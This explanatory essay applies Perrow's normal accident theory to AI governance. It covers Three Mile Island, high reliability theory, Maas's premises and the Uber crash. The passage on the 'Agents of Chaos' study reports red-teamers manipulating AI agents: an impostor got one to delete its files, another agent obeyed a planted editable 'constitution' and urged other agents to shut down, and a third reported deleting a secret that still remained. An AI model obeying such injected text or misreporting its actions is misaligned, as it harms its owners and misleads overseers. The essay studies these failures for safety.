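# Governance prescriptions drawn from the argument that AI accidents are normal

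## What is a normal accident, and what did Perrow say to do about it?

A normal accident stems from the structure of a technology. Several failures, often trivial, interact in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before anyone can stop it. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, introduced the term in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which he enlarged in 1999. He argued that some technologies will have such accidents however well people run them, and that society should consider giving up those whose accidents could be catastrophic. Sociologists and safety engineers have long disputed the claim, and since 2018 several authors have applied it to artificial intelligence and drawn policy recommendations from it.

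### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The reactor had two water circuits. The first, under high pressure, carried heat from the core to the second, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. Dick Piccard (2011), in a *Book Review* for students at Ohio University, retraces Perrow's account. The pumps of the steam circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps came on, but the water was blocked by valves that maintenance workers had closed two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed the problem. As heat built up, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. The operators believed it had shut because a light on the control panel showed only that the command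 to shut had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

All this took thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the core's coolant drained away. Meanwhile, a surge tank seemed about to fill, so the operators cut back the emergency flow of cold water into the core, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry from about 2001, Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

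A presidential commission named inappropriate operator action as the major cause, according to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. Perrow disagreed. Three of the four failures had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. They could not handle the combination, and nobody could say what they should have done until the accident was over.

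Perrow attributes this to two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or grasp at the time. It can arise from parts that sit close together without any functional link, instruments that give only indirect readings, feedback loops, and processes that science only partly understands. It can also arise from shared components, which can produce a common-mode failure, the failure of several parts at once from a single cause. Perrow illustrates the effect of closeness with an oil tanker that scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The ship's design did not connect the oil tank to the engine room, but the gash happened to be where the tank met the pump room. Oil seeped from there into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded.

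Parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is no slack, delay or buffer between them, so a failure in one quickly spreads to the next. The steps of the process cannot be delayed or reordered, and there is only one way to make the product. Any substitute or buffer has to be designed in beforehand, whereas people can improvise one in a loosely coupled process.

Perrow used these properties to distinguish two kinds of accident. A component failure accident follows from one or more failures "linked in an anticipated sequence". A system accident, his other name for a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". The distinction does not depend on frequency or the size of the harm. "Normal" means that the accident is inherent in the system, just as it is normal for people to die although each person dies only once. System accidents are rare. According to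 Piccard, American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that about a tenth of them described accidents, meaning damage to a whole subsystem or more. He called the rest incidents, using the word more narrowly than today's reporting laws do. He thought 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

### The grid

Perrow placed technologies and organisations on a chart with two axes, one running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling. Linear interactions are those that follow the planned sequence or that anyone can foresee. The table lists some of his placements.

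| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms, mining |

A dam can fail disastrously because the failure of one part brings down others, but engineers understand what is happening. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Failures both surprise people and spread faster than they can respond only in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also put aircraft, nuclear weapons, military early warning and recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another) in this category.

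Both axes are matters of degree. Most interactions are linear even in the most complex systems; Piccard suggests perhaps 90 percent, compared with 99 percent in linear systems. A system can also change position. Air traffic control became looser and more linear once technology made separation rules and narrow flight lanes feasible. Systems usually become tighter and more complex for economic reasons, since a plant that reuses its waste heat or runs without reserves is cheaper to operate. American utilities took a compact reactor design from the nuclear navy and scaled it up to save money. Perrow wrote that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving, and far less efficient.

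### Why the usual remedies disappointed him

Perrow argued that redundancy, the obvious remedy for unreliable parts, adds backup devices that can themselves fail and interact with everything around them. He drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced common-mode failures to added complexity, much of which engineers had introduced to reduce those same failures. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet. The coolant tore it loose, it blocked the flow, and part of the fuel melted. Perrow counted this as a component failure accident, though the trouble began with a safety device. No amount of added hardware can rule out system accidents, because designers build safety devices for the emergencies they have thought of, and system accidents are ones they did not foresee.

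Perrow's critics largely agree with him on this point. Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber seals at each critical joint. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, and the presence of the second had helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. But they disagree with Perrow about what follows. They say that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that engineers can instead remove a hazardous material, reduce needless complexity, add interlocks or decouple the parts. That seems right, so Perrow had a strong case against adding more and more safeguards, but a weaker one against safety engineering in general.

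Perrow thought the other standard remedy, better organisation, involved a contradiction. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast, only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, and an operator who departs from procedure may upset something elsewhere. Complexity requires giving operators the freedom to set the manual aside, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. A nuclear plant therefore needs both immediate obedience and independent judgment from the same operators within the same few minutes. Perrow wrote that "we could not find a way to have both". Designers and managers tend to choose central control. He found no solution short of massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency, and he warned against the temptation to adopt a highly centralised, authoritarian form of organisation.

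Perrow's dilemma is real, though less general than he made it. Leveson and colleagues point to aircraft carriers, where the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. This works because the sailor can only move the system toward a state that is nearly always safe, and doesn't need to understand the wider system to do so. The same freedom is more dangerous at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. So the dilemma is most serious where no such safe state exists, or where stopping one process endangers another. A reactor is an example, since its core goes on producing heat for days after a shutdown.

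### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

If neither safeguards nor management can rule out system accidents, we have to decide which systems are worth having. Perrow began by estimating each system's catastrophic potential, meaning the harm its worst plausible accident could do. He included both component failure accidents and system accidents. He also sorted victims into four groups: operators, passengers and other users, bystanders, and fetuses and future generations. He left operators out of the count, and he treated more than 100 passenger deaths as a catastrophe. The last two groups concerned him most, since they are the most numerous and have the least say. By this measure, accidents involving nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and DNA ranked highest. Chemical plants and ships with toxic cargo ranked well below them, with likely deaths in the hundreds.

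Next he estimated what it would cost to obtain the same benefits by other means. He plotted each technology by catastrophic potential and cost of alternatives, and divided the chart into three regions. Piccard reports the result:

- Abandon: nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which combine very high catastrophic potential with alternatives that Perrow thought cheap enough.
- Restrict: some marine transport and DNA research, where the alternatives cost more or the expected benefits justify some risk.
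- Tolerate and improve: chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

Perrow placed chemical plants beside nuclear plants in his grid of complexity and coupling, yet he wanted to keep chemical plants and close nuclear ones. In his scheme, complexity and tight coupling establish that serious accidents will happen, but the decision to live with them depends on how bad they could be and what alternatives exist. Anyone who argues that a technology must stop because its accidents are normal therefore needs to estimate both.

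Perrow called his own estimates impressionistic, and the Columbia reviewer found his economics vague. Perrow conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause serious disruption, but added little more than that a contaminated region might be worse. The reviewer also objected that he counted only accidents and left out the steady harm from ordinary pollution, which matters a good deal when the alternative to uranium is coal. Perrow would have replied that formal cost-benefit analysis is no more neutral, because fifty deaths scattered over a state's roads count the same as fifty in one small town, and risks that people choose count the same as risks that a company imposes on them.

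Perrow also gave advice outside the three categories. In the encyclopedia entry, he recommended making accidents expensive for the firms that cause them, moving plants away from cities, reducing their size and decoupling them. For instance, there is no engineering reason to put pools of spent fuel on top of reactors. In the book, he praised American aviation's confidential reporting system, which received over 4,000 reports a year and promised immunity in all but extreme cases, and he wished for a similar system in nuclear power and shipping.

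Perrow still held to his main point after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) granted that governments and companies could always do more through regulation, design and training, but he argued that some complex systems were "just too dangerous to exist" because no human effort could make them safe.

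### Bad luck in the design, or bad management?

That article presented Fukushima as an example of the cascading disaster that normal accidents produce. Thirteen months later, in *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) withdrew that label. He defined a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but unexpected interactions bring the system down anyway. Fukushima did not qualify because its operator, TEPCO, had just admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, trained its workers poorly and evaded regulations. Perrow wrote that complexity and coupling had aided the disaster but had not caused it.

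Perrow had also long argued that several other famous disasters were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. These included the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people by his figures, the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Chernobyl reactor explosion the same year, and the later Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska. He attributed such accidents to pressure for output, to investigators who find it convenient to blame operators and leave the system alone, and to firms that can pass the cost of disasters on to the public.

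Perrow judged that someone could have prevented the disasters people usually have in mind when they call accidents inevitable. His two tests also do not always agree. The test in the book is whether anyone anticipated the interaction of failures, and the test in the 2012 essay is whether everyone was trying hard. Three Mile Island meets the first test but does less well on the second, because Perrow himself wrote that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argued that trying harder would not have been enough in the end, but the accident itself cannot confirm this because it does not show what would have happened if they had tried harder.

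Perrow's policy survives this difficulty, but for a different reason. Component failure accidents can also be catastrophic, so a plant that competent people could run safely may still deserve closure if competent people will not always run it. The 2011 article relies on this reasoning when it lists failed regulation, ignored warnings and inept disaster response. This argument rests on the ordinary weakness of institutions and does not need interactive complexity, so it gives less reason to think that reform is hopeless.

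### High reliability theory and system safety

High reliability theory starts from organisations that seem to have escaped Perrow's prediction. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, utility grids and firefighting teams, all of which do dangerous work with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the theory's recommended practices. Leaders put safety first and say so consistently, several independent channels check each decision, and the people nearest a problem have authority to act on it. The organisation trains constantly and learns from near misses. Perrow thought two of these practices, redundancy and decentralisation, would fail or backfire in the systems that worried him.

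The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory with high reliability theory in a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. In Perrow's summary, Sagan found that high reliability theory fell short because group interests blocked learning and production pressures won out over safety. Leveson and colleagues are less sure that the record settles the question, since a long list of near misses without an accidental detonation could mean either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked. Their own criticism of high reliability theory is that its proponents chose organisations with good records and then credited whatever practices they found there. Those organisations also had unusual advantages. Their technology was stable, they knew nearly everything technical about it, and in several of them safety was the mission. An aircraft carrier in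 peacetime can also cancel flights in bad weather. A company that must keep changing its product to survive has none of these advantages.

System safety, the engineering tradition to which Leveson belongs, treats an accident as a failure of control over a whole system. Designers and managers set constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them adequately. This can happen without any component failing. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software, working as specified, interpreted normal vibration signals from its unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines. On this view, Perrow was right that complexity and coupling are sources of danger but wrong to treat them as fixed features of an industry, because engineers choose them in each design. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers deliberately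 loosened the coupling.

Perrow's position is closer to that of Leveson and colleagues than the rhetoric suggests, since he also recommended redesign and cited the same example. They differ over how often redesign is possible at a price anyone will pay. Leveson and colleagues concede that linear, loosely coupled designs are often too inefficient to do the job.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics have also charged that no evidence could count against Perrow's theory. They argue that an accident in a complex, tightly coupled system confirms it, while a long safe period doesn't refute it because system accidents are rare, and a disaster that fits the theory badly can be blamed on management. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have placed some systems on the grid based on a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, which would make the grid circular. Leveson and colleagues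 found that the grid matched safety records poorly. Commercial aviation, which is in the dangerous cell, has a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which the grid treats as less dangerous, has a terrible safety record.

Part of Perrow's theory can be tested, but not with overall accident rates, because he predicted what kind of accident a system is prone to. Most accidents everywhere are component failures, so a mine can kill many people without a single system accident, as he said of the mining accidents he reviewed. A fair test would measure the complexity and coupling of particular plants from their design alone, and then look at their accidents. Perrow said that Wolf and Berniker did this for chemical plants in 1999 and that their results supported him. One favourable study of one industry, reported by Perrow himself, is modest evidence, but it does show that such a test is possible.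 No finite record of safety, however, could disprove the claim that a given system must eventually have a system accident.

Perrow accepted one event, the year 2000 computer problem, as evidence against his theory. The 1999 postscript to *Normal Accidents* had treated it as the quintessential normal accident of the time, according to Princeton University Press' summary of the book. Many systems failed that January, but the failures did not spread. Perrow gave much of the credit to repairs made beforehand, but he also conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He concluded that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, and that the links between such systems may be loose enough to keep a failure from spreading.

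## Why would accidents with AI be normal?

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018) argued that many uses of AI combine complexity with tight coupling, and that some may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Paul Scharre and John Borrie had raised a similar worry about autonomous weapons. Maas extended it to AI in general and urged regulators to treat such accidents as a certainty. He wrote before today's language models existed, and many of his examples come from trading, air defence and image recognition.

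### Maas's four premises

Maas's first premise is that AI systems are complex and opaque. All software contains bugs, and he cites an estimate of 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because nobody can formally prove how a trained network will behave, and no simulation covers every situation it will meet in use. After a failure, engineers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a sensor, the training data, a virus or a deliberately misleading input. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses. When two aircraft pass too close, the near miss is obvious, but people may not know what one looks like for an AI system, so they may get little warning before a serious failure.

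The second premise is that many AI systems are tightly coupled and fast. Systems that trade against one another, or that run on large networks, can act before a human supervisor notices an error. Safety devices may not help, partly because they add parts that can fail, as Perrow argued, and partly because people come to trust them too much. Maas's example is the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Operators nominally had to approve each shot, but people in that position can approve a mistaken request out of habit.

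Third, the people who build and run AI systems have goals besides safety. A developer with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep a security incident quiet because the details could reveal how its system works. Operators also trade safety for performance. Software that probes networks for weaknesses, for instance, is useful because it tries unexpected things quickly.

Fourth, competition makes these problems worse. Rivals act on poor information, speed up their own systems, and try to deceive or hack their opponents' systems. The extreme case is a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a conflict as suddenly as trading algorithms have crashed markets. Competition also tempts developers to release systems early, even when they want to be careful.

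The third and fourth premises make accidents more likely without making them more normal. If an AI company suppresses an anomaly to meet a deadline, the accident that follows is no more normal than Fukushima was in Perrow's later view. These premises support regulation, but they also weaken the claim that the accidents are unavoidable, because regulators can change what companies gain from carelessness.

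### Two exceptions and a list of remedies

Maas allowed for two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. The first is where human institutions slow down the effects of a decision. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be badly biased, but courts and prisons take time to act on its advice, so people have a chance to find the errors. The second is where everyone involved gains from safety, as in healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, so even rivals have a reason to share lessons.

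The first exception follows from Perrow's theory because a slow institution provides slack, so the exception holds only while the institution stays slow. The second fits the theory less well. Everyone at a nuclear plant also wants to avoid a meltdown, and Perrow argued that this is not enough to prevent one. A shared interest in safety helps people learn from past accidents, but it does not make the system less tightly coupled.

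Maas conceded that nobody has a clear answer to how to prevent normal accidents, and he called his own proposals "largely speculative". He was somewhat hopeful because people can configure AI in more ways than they can a nuclear plant. His proposals were:

- Regulators should not rely only on a human supervisor, who may end up simply taking the blame.
- Regulators and developers should look for ways to loosen the coupling of AI systems.
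- They should make the systems less opaque, and support research on explainable AI and AI safety.
- They should limit a system's autonomy or speed outside the setting it was meant for.
- The law should push organisations to put safety first and to share good practices and incident reports.
- Regulators should promote variety among AI systems and networks, so that one flaw does not bring down many at once.

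He thought the precautionary principle, which permits action against serious risks before the evidence is complete, could justify many of these measures. He also noted that unforeseeable accidents create problems for liability and insurance, but he did not resolve them. He did not consider abandoning a technology, which was Perrow's most drastic option, or estimate the worst possible harm or the cost of alternatives.

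### A checklist for AI systems

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns the theory into a procedure for people to follow before they deploy a system. They first list everything the AI can affect and estimate, for each item, the most damage a hostile person could do by taking control of the AI. They then rate coupling and complexity to get a risk of system accidents, from low to catastrophic. A separate rating covers the scale of the damage and who would suffer it. This rating depends on the physical energy in the system and on the "knowledge gap", meaning how far the use of a technology has outrun people's understanding of it.

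Williams and Yampolskiy's most useful addition is a set of questions about whether a person could step in: how long an output takes to have an effect, whether anyone can see what the system is doing, how often anyone looks, and whether they can correct it. Under the resulting rules, the operator should add monitoring if effects follow quickly and nobody can see or nobody is watching what the system does. If the AI cannot go offline without disrupting the system, the operator needs a backup that doesn't use AI. Williams and Yampolskiy also rate the AI for autonomy, complexity of goals, ability to escape confinement and resemblance to a human. Above a certain level, they would have the operator treat it as a weak human adversary.

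They apply the procedure to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay gets the highest rating for system accidents, because social networks are complex and tightly coupled, but a low rating for damage to others. A system can therefore be very prone to accidents without being very dangerous. Their estimates of damage are less reliable. They estimate that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, but their footnote describes one that caught the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

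The procedure has two weaknesses. First, physical energy is a poor guide to the harm that software can do, since a computer counts as low-energy even when it controls a bank account. Second, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend more centralised control around the AI when the risk of system accidents is medium or higher. They say elsewhere that centralisation tightens coupling, so their recommendation raises Perrow's dilemma again and does not resolve it.

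### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

Maas had little direct evidence about AI agents, which were rare in 2018. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) supplied some in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model persistent memory, tools and messaging. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

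The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent declined to give a stranger a social security number but handed over the whole email that contained it. An impostor copied the owner's display name, opened a new private channel, and got an agent to delete its memory and configuration files. Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. He added invented holidays with instructions for each, and on one of them the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the document to another agent without being asked. In another test, two agents that had to answer each other's messages kept replying for at least nine days.

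In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so, with her approval, it reset its entire email program. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server, and the agent's owner could no longer use the agent's mail. This closely resembles the valve light failure at Three Mile Island, because in both cases people received a report of the action instead of its result.

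Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents also withstood many attacks. One resisted more than 14 variations on a trick using fake administrator commands, and another warned a fellow agent that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation. Most of the failures happened because someone tried to cause them, so they are weak evidence about accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in a public database. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) is more relevant because it documents unsafe behaviour by agents after ordinary errors in their environment, with no attacker involved.

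V. Anantha Nageswaran, chief economic adviser to the Government of India, took a stronger view of *Agents of Chaos* in the Indian newspaper Mint in May 2026. He argued that networks of agents have both of Perrow's properties "in acute form", because their possible interactions are effectively infinite and a corrupted memory file affects every later session. Since nobody can list the failures in advance, he wanted anyone deploying agents in high-stakes settings to bear the burden of proof and to test them in isolation for a long time first. If the failures look too severe, he argued, society should not deploy the agents broadly.

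The study does not support all of this. Nageswaran wrote that nobody had predicted the failures, but Shapira and colleagues matched them to five of the ten categories in a 2025 list of common security risks for language model applications. Failures of such well-known kinds are hardly system accidents. The coupling was not always tight, either. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, people had to start most of the agents' actions, and the nine-day exchange did little harm. There was at least one real surprise, when an agent mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two.

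Nageswaran's case for caution can still hold despite these objections, because he also argued that the people who would be harmed had no say in the decision to deploy. That point applies whether or not the failures were foreseeable.

### Opacity is not the same as complexity

Maas moves quickly from the opacity of AI models to interactive complexity, but the two are different. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, distinguishes a complicated system, which has many intricate parts but remains predictable, from a complex one, whose behaviour arises from interactions and cannot be worked out from the parts alone. A model can be impossible to understand internally and still be a single part with a simple role, while a few transparent programs can interact in ways that nobody expected. A neural network's internal components are also parts that interact unpredictably, but if we count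 them separately, almost any wrong answer from a model becomes a system accident, and the term is no longer useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly says that anyone applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment should describe the relevant interactions.

Suppose a housing office uses an AI model to draft letters to tenants, and a clerk reads, corrects and posts each one. The model is opaque, and it will sometimes get the rent wrong. But the arrangement is linear, because everyone understands the order of the steps, and loosely coupled, because a letter can wait until tomorrow and the clerk can write one by hand. Perrow's grid puts the post office in the same category.

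Now suppose the office uses the same model to run a group of agents that share a memory and have live access to its email and bank accounts. One agent notes that a bill is due. A second pays it, but the bank's confirmation arrives late, so the agent records the payment as unconfirmed. A third agent, which handles unfinished tasks, pays the bill again and writes in the shared memory that unconfirmed payments need repeating. The other agents follow this note, and by morning the office has paid hundreds of bills twice. Each step looks reasonable, but the shared memory spreads one agent's improvised rule to the others, and nobody has time to intervene. This group is complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant, though its worst accident would be far less harmful.

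The office could also arrange its agents in other ways:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A chain of agents, each passing its work to the next, with automatic payment at the end | A group of agents with shared memory and live accounts |
| **Loose coupling** | An assistant that drafts letters for a clerk | A group of agents with shared memory whose payments wait for approval |

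A cascade of errors through a chain of agents is not necessarily a normal accident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's error can pass silently to the next and grow more serious at each step. It cites a study of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task in turn. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. That is tight coupling, but the error follows the planned route, so a designer can foresee it and put a check there. In a passage quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI told the American standards agency NIST that an incident might result from "the specific order and combination of tool calls" even if no single safeguard fails, which is closer to interactive complexity.

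The same model appears in every cell of the table, so its opacity cannot determine the risk of a system accident. That risk depends heavily on how the system around the model is arranged. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, reports that designs in which all agents draw on a shared pool were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised designs absorbed local errors.

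People can also change such arrangements far more easily than they can rebuild a reactor. They can test a copy of the software until it fails, restore an earlier version, or remove an agent's access to the bank. But restoring the software does not undo its effects on the outside world. The owner in *Agents of Chaos* could reinstall his agent's email program, but nobody can take back a disclosed social security number. Copying also spreads flaws. When two agents in the study received a warning that someone had hijacked their owner's Discord account, both checked by asking for confirmation on Discord. They congratulated each other on their caution, although a hijacker could have given the same answer. This was a common-mode failure, so the second agent's agreement made them more confident but no safer.

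### From inevitable accidents to inevitable catastrophe

Even if a group of agents is certain to have some system accident eventually, it doesn't follow that any particular accident was inevitable. An article on AIhub argues that explaining a failure by an agent's "autonomous behavior" hides the people responsible for it. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, people trained it, approved its use, and gave it permission to do so. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, the agent that obeyed the impostor could have checked the owner's permanent user number instead of the display name, which Shapira and colleagues recommend as a partial fix on Discord. They think other failures are more fundamental, because language models process instructions and data as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. That may make some successful attack inevitable, but it does not explain why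 a given agent had the power to delete its own files.

It also does not follow that a catastrophe is inevitable. Perrow's claim was about accidents, and nearly all the system accidents he attributed to American nuclear plants ended without a melted core. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), however, summarises him as holding that catastrophic failure is a "structural inevitability" in complex, tightly coupled systems.

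A system accident can be much more likely than a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 1 percent chance of a system accident each month, and that one in a thousand such accidents is a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70 percent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99999^120, or about 0.12 percent. Both would approach certainty if the system ran forever, but no system does. For this reason, Samir Shrivastava and colleagues, whom Williams and Yampolskiy quote, wrote that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes."

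The number of systems matters as much as how long they run. If a thousand such systems operate independently for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere rises to about 70 percent. Nageswaran's worry about millions of agents is reasonable if each has some chance of causing a catastrophe. But a million assistants that draft letters for clerks may make many errors without causing one. An argument that catastrophe is likely needs evidence about what the agents can access and how much harm they could do there, which Perrow's grid does not provide.

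## What does sorting AI risk into accident, misuse and structure do to policy?

Many people who discuss AI policy use a simpler division than Perrow's, between accident and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use a system wrongly, such as criminals who fake a voice to deceive someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out a great deal and leads policymakers to consider too few remedies. They added a structural perspective, which concerns the incentives and environment of the people who build and use a technology.

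### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm. If that step was a malicious act, these people propose restricting access to the technology, reviewing research before publication, or punishing the offender. If it was a malfunction, they propose making the system more robust and easier to interpret, or want its engineers to be more careful. In either case, the aim is to change what one party does. Similarly, *AI through the looking glass* (2024), a study of 32 professionals who work on AI for farming and food, notes that ethics guidelines for AI often concentrate on the responsibilities and skills of designers.

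The structural perspective starts with the question of whether the risk would have changed much if the person at the end of the causal chain had behaved differently. If it would have stayed about the same, because others face the same pressures, a policy aimed at that person will achieve little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

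Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies planned to mobilise by train, and the timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause and widen a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe while running as intended, and no engineer or saboteur was to blame.

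### Causes in both directions

AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state having weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A resulting war need not involve any autonomous weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this is. They also mention monopolies, lost jobs and eroded privacy, all of which AI could cause without malfunctioning. Making AI more reliable would not remedy these harms and could make some of them worse, since a better tracking system is a greater threat to submarines.

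Existing structures can also make AI more dangerous by rewarding people for taking risks with it. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could have serious accidents, but he expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Maas described the same pressure in his premises about competing goals and rivalry. Within a country, regulation and legal liability can counter this pressure, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulators often lack the money and expertise. No authority can impose such rules between countries, so governments have to agree on where to draw lines, how to monitor them and how to punish violations.

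### The Uber crash

In early 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that later investigations found the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit.

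The three categories suggest different remedies for the same death.

| Category | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | The car did not stop for a person it had detected | Better braking software, more testing, more careful engineers |
| **Misuse** | Engineers knowingly ran a car without its emergency brake | Ethical rules for engineers, punishment for those responsible |
| **Structure** | The company and the market rewarded visible progress over safety | Safety regulation, legal liability for the company |

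Misuse is the worst fit because nobody intended harm, though a decision to disable a safety device could still qualify, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use and treat malice as only the clearest case. The accident category at first led people to the wrong component, but that was an error in the early diagnosis, and any competent accident investigation would have found the disabled brake.

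The structural explanation adds a reason to expect similar crashes. If Uber had replaced these engineers, their successors would have faced the same worries about competitors and their jobs. Individual decisions still matter. One manager who insisted on keeping the brake could probably have saved this pedestrian, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped. The case is good evidence that technical fixes are not enough, but it does little to show that they are useless. A rule against testing on public roads with the emergency brake disabled would also serve all three purposes, since it sets a requirement for engineers, defines a violation, and removes the competitive advantage of breaking it.

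In Perrow's terms, the crash was a component failure accident rather than a normal accident, because anyone could have foreseen that a car with its emergency brake disabled might fail to stop. He would also have recognised the pressure for output behind it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses system safety engineers' distinction between a loss and a hazard, which is a condition that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. The disabled brake was a hazard as soon as the car went on the road, and an inspector could have found it before anyone died.

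### Where does a normal accident fall?

A normal accident is unintended, but it arises from how a system is arranged, so it resembles a structural risk. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a classification of what can go wrong when AI agents communicate, includes risks from "unsafe combinations of safe components". Improving each component separately may not remove such a risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual gives two answers for Three Mile Island. If the maintenance workers had left the emergency valves open, the core might well have survived that day. But Perrow claimed that the operators would eventually have faced some other combination of failures they couldn't handle. A change in one person's behaviour can therefore prevent a particular normal accident without much reducing the risk of another.

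Structural risk is still broader than Perrow's theory, which is about systems that fail, because it also includes harm from systems that work. The railways of 1914 were tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because their timetables left no slack, yet the supposed harm came from their successful operation. Perrow also used "structure" to mean the arrangement of a system's parts, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it mainly to mean the pressures on the people around the system.

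These meanings call for different policies. Even if the housing office described earlier were careful, well funded and free of competitors, its group of agents might still pay bills twice. Better incentives would not fix that unless they led someone to rearrange the agents. Widespread use of the letter-drafting assistant could put many clerks out of work without any malfunction, and decoupling would not address that harm.

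### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

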